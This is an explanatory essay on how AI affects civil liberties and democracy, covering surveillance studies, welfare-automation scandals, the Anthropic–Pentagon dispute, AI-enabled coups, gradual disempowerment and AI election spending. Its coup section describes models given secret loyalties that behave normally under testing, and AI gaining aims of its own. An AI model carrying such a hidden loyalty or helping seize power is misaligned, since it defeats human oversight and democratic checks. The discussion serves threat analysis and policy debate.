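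Unlike the weather, the police's AI purchases weren't random, so some other feature of the prefectures that bought more might explain the result. The researchers tested several possibilities, including past unrest, police hiring and the career ambitions of local officials, and none explained it. They don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Even with these limits, the study is better evidence than a list of what the technology could do. It also captures a harm that court records would miss, since people who decide not to protest have no arrest to challenge.

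Beraja and colleagues also found that the relationship works in the other direction. A company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Some were for commercial customers. The contracts also tripled the chance that the company would begin exporting.

A later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), looked at which countries buy these exports. It found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and more likely to get it from China, especially after unrest at home. The 2023 version of the paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced Chinese technology, so the pattern seems specific to Chinese surveillance AI.

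The purchases coincide with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but that doesn't show that the technology caused the decline. A president who plans to jail the opposition has reason to order cameras and dismiss judges in the same year, and might have dismissed the judges even without the cameras. The export study is therefore weaker evidence of causation than the study of Chinese police.

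### Wrongful arrests and false debts in democracies

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, for stealing watches from a shop, a theft he had not committed. State police had run a blurry image from the shop's security video through facial-recognition software, which returned his old driving-licence photograph as a possible match. Detectives then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft, and she picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours.

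The facial-recognition software produced the false match, but the police decided to arrest Williams. The line-up that seemed to confirm the match was not an independent check. The software had already searched a huge collection of photographs for someone who resembled the thief, so a witness comparing faces with the same video was quite likely to choose him. Detroit settled Williams's federal lawsuit in 2024, paying him $300,000 and agreeing that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a facial-recognition match alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

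Australia's "Robodebt" scheme harmed far more people with much simpler software. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two differed, it often divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. The system would calculate her income as A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year and bill her for the supposed overpayment.

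That calculation used no machine learning and could be done by hand. The harm came from a policy of treating an average as proof and leaving people to disprove it, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Automation made the harm much larger. Staff who checked each discrepancy had started about 20,000 cases a year, and the new system could start that many in a week. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, condemned the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

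The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a mixed case. For several years the tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit claims by risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether claimants were Dutch citizens, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

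Machine learning helped officials decide whom to investigate, but they also picked out whole childminding agencies by hand. The rule that ruined parents could make them repay an entire year's allowance over a small missed payment or a missing form. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, legislators and judges as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the next month. Banning machine learning would have prevented some of the harm to Dutch parents but none of the harm to Australians.

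### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In these three cases, courts and inquiries dealt with the harm years after it happened. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is about whether a company can rule out certain uses of its AI in advance.

The department began using Claude in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic that July. In September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

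US agencies buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and consider this legal. When analysts had to read such records, they could look closely at only a few people. An AI model could read all of them and compile something like a file on every American. A rule that permits every lawful use therefore permits much more surveillance than it did when legislators wrote the surveillance laws, which is why a company might object to surveillance that is lawful.

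NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. He says the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas", and that current AI isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

The department argues that a commander can't depend on software that might refuse a lawful task. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary, says the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov that could do more national security work, but kept its two limits. A democratic argument also supports the department, because Americans can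 vote out the politicians who command the army but can't vote out Amodei.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The defence department ordered its staff to remove Claude, Anthropic's AI model, within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their defence work.

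Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the first law defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that openly enforcing the terms of a contract didn't fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that the government had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

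The second law covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one, reasoning that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't let the government blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

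On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider the case, which concerns surveillance and weapons. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes its argument that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every government contractor. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about advanced AI in support of the government.

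On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that the company forbids the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions would be much broader than the two in Anthropic's petition.

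None of this is evidence that the Pentagon has used Claude to watch Americans, and neither ruling settles whether mass surveillance would be lawful. The clearest harm to civil liberties that a court has found so far is the government's punishment of a company for criticising it, which Judge Lin described and which did not require AI. The dispute also shows that a company's refusal can achieve little by itself, because the department can switch to a supplier that accepts its terms.

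### Online censorship and the wider trend

*Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) is the latest annual survey of internet freedom by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors democracy. Capital FM's *Kenya ranks fourth in Africa for internet freedom, scores 56 globally* (2026) reports that conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and improved in eight, the sixteenth yearly decline in a row. *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) covered 72 countries, so the two years' totals aren't directly comparable.

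Governments can impose the harshest kind of censorship without AI. According to Bianet's *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* (2026), Iran cut off the internet nationwide for about 88 days from February 2026, the longest national shutdown Freedom House has recorded. But a shutdown also stops banks and businesses from working. 24 Kanal's *Интернет под давлением* (2026) describes governments increasingly blocking particular platforms and services instead.

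Selective censorship takes labour because someone has to decide what to block. Software can sort millions of posts far faster than human censors, and governments can buy censorship technology abroad. Freedom House (2025) reports that Pakistan installed a system from a Chinese company that helps run China's own internet controls. That system may not use machine learning to block websites, since a system can do so just by checking their addresses against a list.

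Democracies also pressure people over what they publish. *Team America*, by a member of the American free speech group FIRE, describes a $15 million contract between the US Department of Homeland Security and ZeroFox, a cybersecurity company that uses AI to search for officials' personal details online. In October 2026 ZeroFox asked an Icelandic web host to take down a site with a searchable, leaked list of more than 40,000 department employees. The host refused, but a British company that managed the site's address disabled the address. FIRE doesn't know whether ZeroFox was involved in that. The AI could at most have found the site, and people made the decision to try to have it removed. FIRE considers the list protected speech, though some people on it might worry about their safety.

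Age checks are a more ordinary way AI affects what people can do online. Australia banned children under 16 from social media in December 2025, and some platforms now use software that estimates a person's age from their face. Freedom House warns that these checks endanger privacy and that repressive governments could use them for surveillance. *Age assurance reshapes the internet as platform accountability gains ground*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, objects that the warnings about repression rest on theoretical examples from Turkey and China, and that estimating someone's age is very different from verifying their identity. That distinction is sound as long as the company deletes the picture and doesn't link the estimate to a name.

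AI use has grown while internet freedom has declined, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Freedom of all kinds had been falling since the mid-2000s, well before facial recognition worked reliably. In HeraldNet's *It’s a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026), Freedom House's researchers blame military coups, wars, elected leaders who weaken the checks on their power, and harsher repression by established autocrats. They write that the share of people living in free countries fell from 46 percent in 2005 to 21 percent. Most of that fall comes from Freedom House moving India from "free" to "partly free" in 2021.

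Causation could also run the other way, as it partly did in China, where unrest led police to buy AI. Or a separate event, such as a coup, could lead to both censorship and new surveillance equipment. Freedom can also increase while AI spreads. Prothom Alo's *ইন্টারনেট স্বাধীনতায় বাংলাদেশের উন্নতি, গণমাধ্যম নিয়ে উদ্বেগ* (2026) reports that Bangladesh had the largest improvement in internet freedom for the second year running. Freedom House credits this to the 2024 uprising that overthrew the country's government and the reforms that followed.

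To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need some places to adopt it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to politics. For example, if a chip shortage delayed delivery of a system to half of a country's police forces by a year, researchers could compare protests and arrests in the two halves during that year.

### Legitimate uses and safeguards

Police and welfare agencies have good reasons to use this software. Facial recognition can help find a missing child or a violent suspect, and matching records can reveal underpaid benefits as well as overpaid ones. London's Metropolitan Police said in July 2025 that scanning faces in public had led to more than 1,000 arrests since the start of 2024. That figure doesn't show how many people officers would have caught anyway, but the benefit is probably real. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) also point to benefits for consumers and businesses.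 They want governments to regulate the technology's global spread so that it doesn't help countries become more autocratic, but they don't propose a general ban.

Some safeguards limit who the police can look for. South Wales Police scanned crowds against a watchlist and almost immediately deleted the data of people who didn't match. The Court of Appeal still ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide who went on the list and where to put the cameras. Clear rules on both would make it harder to turn a search for violent offenders into a search for protesters. Other safeguards apply after the software has produced a result. Detroit's rule about independent evidence would probably have kept Williams out of jail, and requiring the government to prove a debt before collecting it would have stopped most of Robodebt.

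Having a person approve each decision is a weaker protection than it sounds. An official who has 30 seconds for each case, or who must justify every decision to overrule the software, will usually accept its recommendation. Reviewers need time, access to the evidence and the authority to say no, so the software saves less labour than intended.

These safeguards also need someone who can enforce them against the government. Williams could sue the police, Australians could take their welfare agency to court, and Dutch legislators could question ministers in public. People in Heilongjiang have no comparable way to challenge a system that covers 30 million faces, and a government that wants to suppress protest has no reason to provide one.

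## Could the loss of democracy itself be the catastrophe?

Robert Williams could sue Detroit's police because American courts can overrule them. If AI helped a government permanently escape every such check, nobody could correct anything it did later. Some researchers therefore think that harm to democracy could become an existential catastrophe or help cause one. They suggest that a small group could use AI to seize power, or that governments and companies could gradually stop needing people. They also suggest that many smaller harms could add up until society collapses, and that weakened institutions could fail to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

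### Can a catastrophe be existential if nobody dies?

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts his definition and concludes that a repressive autocracy like the one in George Orwell's *1984* would qualify if it became stable. Such a world government could read every message, arrest critics before they organised and teach children that nobody ever lived differently. If neither its subjects nor their descendants could ever replace it, humanity would have lost the ability to choose its future almost as completely as if it had died out.

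Dictatorships have usually ended, so the question is whether AI could make one permanent. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by irregular means after the Second World War. Coups by insiders removed about two-thirds of them, popular uprisings about a tenth, and foreign intervention about one in twenty. AI could make coups and uprisings much rarer if it replaced the generals who might plot them and identified protesters. It might also solve the problem of succession by enforcing a dead ruler's instructions. But a foreign rival could still defeat the regime, so a permanent dictatorship would probably have to cover the whole world or belong to a group of regimes that left one another alone.

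Not everyone accepts this wider meaning of "existential". Swoboda and his colleagues proposed keeping the word mainly for extinction. Extinction is permanent, but nobody living under a dictatorship can know that it will last. Many Europeans in 1941 must have thought Nazi rule was there to stay, yet it ended four years later. People also disagree about what humanity's potential is. Someone who values order above liberty might think a peaceful world autocracy would fulfill it.

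Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, considers a related objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing its recovery. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This interconnection explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic.

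A worldwide dictatorship that lasted sixty years would be a terrible harm, but later generations could still recover from it. So evidence that AI damages democracy shows an existential risk only if there is also some reason to think AI could stop people from ever repairing the damage.

### Coups that need fewer people

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and within three hours legislators had entered the building and voted to end martial law. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this protection depends on rulers needing other people's cooperation, and that AI could remove that need. If Yoon had sent armed robots that obeyed only him, they would not have held back as many of the soldiers did.

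A simple model shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose a plot fails if anyone it depends on refuses, and each person decides independently. The table gives the chance that nobody refuses.

| People the plot needs | Each has a 1% chance of refusing | Each has a 3% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Almost zero |

Real plots can survive a few refusals, and people often wait to see what others do. Still, a plotter who could replace 495 of 500 helpers with obedient machines would have much less to fear from refusals.

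Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways to get such machines. A head of government could order military and police AI to obey him personally. A developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served the company's chief executive when it mattered. If that model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and run huge numbers of copies as strategists, hackers and weapons designers.

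*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their models internally, gives an example in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have exclusive, unrestricted use of their company's next system and, without proper oversight, begin to use it to gather power. Companies do have models that outsiders cannot use, including the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack was far from overthrowing a government.

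The plotters would also have to stay in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company with a temporary lead in AI might make it permanent, for example by claiming sources of power that nobody uses yet, filing patents on an enormous scale or shaping regulation in its own favour. Economic growth could also widen the lead if larger economies grew faster. Suppose an economy of size 1 grows by 10 percent in a year, one of size 2 grows by 20 percent, and their growth rates keep rising in proportion to their size. After five years the larger economy would be more than four times the size of the smaller. Whether AI will cause this kind of growth is as uncertain as the intelligence explosion itself.

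Developers partly decide how obedient an AI is. Copies of one model tend to respond alike, so a model that reliably refused unlawful orders could stop a whole automated army, whereas a single soldier who refuses usually can't. Davidson and his colleagues want developers and governments to build in such refusals, check models for secret loyalties and give several independent bodies access to the most capable systems. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that armed forces will resist the refusals. Someone would also have to decide during a crisis which orders are lawful, and a leader may claim that his are, as Yoon did.

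Rival AI systems could help as well. A parliament with its own AI might detect a plot, and a company that tried to dominate the country would face competitors with similar models. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that developers catch up within months, so a plotter's advantage probably wouldn't last long. This protection would be much weaker if the army, the police and parliament all bought the same model, because a secret loyalty in that model could affect all three.

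The plotters would also have to trust AI to seize power for them, and would have few human forces to restrain it if it turned out to have aims of its own. A coup could therefore lead to the loss of control that Hinton fears, even if the people who began it thought they were in charge.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power even if nobody plots to take it and AI does what it is told. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, and partly because these systems depend on human work. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she can pay for it because someone employs her too. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer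 spending makes up about 70 percent.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, and companies that keep human staff lose business to companies that don't.
2. People earn and spend a smaller share of the economy's income, so their strikes and boycotts matter less.
3. The state gets more of its taxes from AI profits and needs fewer human soldiers, police and officials, so it loses less by ignoring its citizens.
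4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.
5. People may still vote, but they no longer have much power to make anyone act on the result.

Democracy could be lost even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, so solving the alignment problem for individual systems would not prevent it. A country would also find it hard to avoid replacing people with AI, because if it kept them in its army and civil service for the sake of democracy, it might fall behind a rival that didn't.

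Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people might be richer than today, through government payments or shares in companies, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction. That is the least supported part of their case, because it requires the people who still own companies or hold office either to let everyone else starve or to be unable to prevent it.

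### Would people keep their bargaining power?

The best historical evidence for the argument comes from states that depend on oil. A government that gets most of its income from oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Several Gulf monarchies work this way, giving their citizens generous benefits but little political power. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries over two centuries and found no general tendency for resources such as oil to make them less democratic. Other researchers do find this effect from the 1970s onwards, when many governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. The comparison with oil states is better support for a warning about countries with weak institutions than for a prediction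 about all countries.

Pensioners are another awkward case for Kulveit and colleagues. Most do no paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote. This suggests people can keep political power without being economically necessary. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials, whose cooperation the state still needs and who expect to grow old themselves. No country has ever stopped needing almost everyone's work at once, so no historical case can settle the disagreement.

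People might also keep influence as owners of companies and land. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' decline was slow, though, and didn't leave them destitute. People with no property would be worse off.

Government payments, such as the universal basic income that Hinton recommends, would replace lost wages but not necessarily lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens who depend on the state for their income have less leverage over it, and the state has more over them. Alaska, for example, pays residents a yearly share of the earnings from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and two years later Alaskans elected a successor who had promised to restore it. So a government can withhold such payments,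 but voters can punish it as long as elections still work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh model only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process. People who see their influence shrinking may form movements, strike, elect different governments or refuse to use the technology. They may do so before AI has replaced them, because they act on what they expect. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, the belief that AI is about to make people powerless could provoke a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

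This makes a smooth loss of power less likely, but it isn't entirely reassuring, since Jedlička expects serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, but argue that companies would use their wealth to influence the state and culture, the institutions people would rely on to resist. Whether resistance works may depend on timing, because a general strike is a powerful threat only while the economy needs its workers.

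Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption therefore matters here too, because if AI spreads over decades, people will have time to write protections into law while they can still enforce them. Part of the theory is also testable. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so a long and steep fall would support Kulveit and colleagues, and continued stability would count against them. They also propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex legislation becomes. The last measure would be hard to interpret, because legislation was complex long before AI.

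### Could smaller harms add up to a collapse?

Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as the sudden takeover Hinton describes, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative scenario, many AI harms that aren't existential by themselves gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms that worried Timnit Gebru, which Hinton considered less existentially serious, could contribute to an existential catastrophe.

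Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Forgeries have made it hard to know what to believe, and surveillance has discouraged people from speaking freely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots begin, and governments that have lost the public's trust can't restore order or cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

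Each step could make the next one worse, but societies also repair themselves. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and every disruption removes five. If it recovers four points before the next disruption, it loses one point each time and runs out after about a hundred disruptions. If it recovers all five, it can go on indefinitely. The theory therefore depends on whether AI does damage faster than people repair it, and nobody has measured either rate. Jedlička's complaint about missing feedback applies here because Kasirzadeh's story describes the damage in detail but includes little about repairs.

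The theory is also hard to refute. Kasirzadeh writes that harms become critical when they cross certain thresholds, but she leaves the values of those thresholds to later work. Her diagram of the process has no units of time and allows for temporary recoveries. If a country suffered a deepfake scandal and a blackout but was doing well ten years later, a supporter of the theory could say that the recovery was temporary or that the threshold was further off. Kasirzadeh argues that complexity makes the theory more realistic, and she calls for simulations and early-warning monitoring. That monitoring could test the theory only if researchers said beforehand which results would count against it, such as public trust and power grid reliability both improving as AI spread.

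Even the contrast between "decisive" and "accumulative" is less clear than it looks. A cyberattack that blacks out three continents is so large that it might cause a disaster in a healthy society too. The story would be better evidence for accumulation if today's institutions could easily survive the final shock.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. They treat present AI as an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to but is not necessarily one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead them to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

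Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several such connections. Social media algorithms that reward outrage may polarise voters and make their representatives less willing to compromise, so laws against serious dangers don't pass. In a pandemic, false information may persuade people not to quarantine or get vaccinated. Rivalry over AI may lead countries or companies to neglect safety, which would make Hinton's scenario more likely. The rivalry could also tempt a government to develop biological weapons, which the world spends little to prevent. They repeat Ord's comparison that the Biological Weapons Convention has a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

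They don't estimate the strength of any of these connections. Suppose the chance of an existential pandemic this century is 1 percent, and distrust of government raises it by a quarter, to 1.25 percent. Restoring trust would then reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which could be worth a great deal. If distrust raised the risk by only a hundredth, the reduction would be 0.01 points. The argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about democratic institutions, but without such estimates they can't work out how much weight to give it.

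A loss of privacy could also reduce one existential risk while increasing another. A government that read everyone's messages might catch someone building a pandemic virus, but its surveillance could also make permanent dictatorship more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out AI's benefits, so their map can't show the overall effect.

### How much power do AI companies have now?

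Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $183 billion in the year to April 2021, which would have ranked it 54th among countries by GDP. The comparison overstates Alphabet's size, because revenue counts everything a company sells, whereas GDP subtracts the cost of what businesses buy from one another. Still, such companies do have leverage over governments. When Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news in 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news on its site until the two reached an agreement. Governments also have leverage over companies, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed.

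The 2026 American midterms offer newer evidence, because AI companies and their investors spent heavily to influence who would write the laws on AI. Most attention went to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) names OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among its funders. The group supports candidates from either party who favour a single national approach to regulating AI. Its advertisements were to discuss subjects such as immigration and the economy, possibly without mentioning AI, so a voter could see one without learning what its funders wanted.

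Its network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in all. The network has a non-profit arm that can pay for issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

The network's clearest success came in New York. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, the network's Democratic affiliate spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress who had backed AI regulation. Bores lost in June and blamed AI "oligarchs". He might have lost anyway, and one race isn't enough to tell how much the money mattered.

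The industry was also divided. Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. This split makes any one company less likely to get the laws it wants, but both sides still depended on a few very rich donors.

The two largest AI networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, according to an Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports Leading the Future's explanation that money does more in primaries, where candidates need to become known. In November, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina lost despite $4.8 million in support from two AI-linked committees. House candidates backed by Leading the Future's Republican arm lost in Montana and North Carolina.

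Dozens of the group's other candidates won, but Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that the group gave most of its money to people already expected to win. Its success rate is therefore a very poor measure of its influence. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions. This partly supports Jedlička's expectation that people will push back, although Democrats did well nationally for many other reasons.

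The spending fits the fourth step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which companies use their wealth to influence the law. But tobacco companies did the same without AI, and Leading the Future copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. The rest of the argument concerns a state that no longer needs its citizens, whereas in 2026 the donors still had to persuade citizens to vote their way. The election provides even less evidence about coups or a general collapse.

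Some of the money's influence may never show up in election results. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators out of regulating AI at all. If she is right, a legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill, and there would be no vote on record. Researchers could look for this by comparing how the bills legislators introduced changed after the spending began, between those who faced a serious primary challenge and similar legislators who did not.

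## Does attention to one danger come at the expense of the other?

When money deters legislators from regulating AI, it sets back both people who fear extinction and people who fear surveillance. But some of Hinton's critics argue that talk of extinction takes attention or resources away from present harms, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. Experiments have found no consistent sign of this in people's opinions, and recent laws address both dangers, though often in separate rules. Nobody has properly tested whether research money and specialists have moved from one danger to the other. The sharpest conflict is over liberty, because some ways of preventing an AI catastrophe would require governments to watch people more closely.

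### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered 69 predictions before collecting their data, so they couldn't pick a convenient result afterwards and claim they had expected it.

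One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with the opening lines of the article. A second group read about harms AI causes now, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

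Participants then rated one or more of three things: how capable AI was of causing a harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. In the first experiment, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about capability. They then realised that "capability" might mix up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about those separately. In June they asked 4,800 Americans about all three.

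The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. With 69 predictions, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi raised the p-values to allow for this.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
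| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
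| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If this had distracted them from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of those seven ratings rose, mostly by amounts that could be chance. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly missing statistical significance at the 5 percent level. This is the study's best evidence for distraction, but the fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had people rate every statement instead of one picked at random.

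Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were imagining human extinction. They may have been imagining something milder, or they may have rated immediate harms such as job losses so near the top of the scale that they had little room to rate extinction higher.

The experiments are evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that more fear of extinction leaves less for its other dangers. They are weaker evidence about news coverage, because participants read the extinction headlines in addition to whatever else they had seen that week. A newspaper has limited space, so a story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest. The experiments also measured opinions after a single reading, which can't show whether a foundation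 funded different research, a specialist changed jobs or a parliament ran out of time.

Narayanan had once made the distraction argument himself, but when the study came out he said he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that neither individuals nor the groups that lobby governments had been distracted. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

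### What the public worries about

Extinction ranks low when pollsters ask Americans about several AI dangers together. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. In it, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of it eliminating many jobs, and 33 percent of human extinction.

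| "High risk" that AI leads to | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Democrats worried most about all three dangers, including extinction, although they should have worried less about the other two if fear of extinction displaced other worries. That pattern fits Hoes and Gilardi's results, but it is weak evidence against displacement because partisanship could explain all of it. People who dislike an administration that is friendly to AI companies may think worse of everything AI does. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar split on AI's risks in general, which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered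 very serious.

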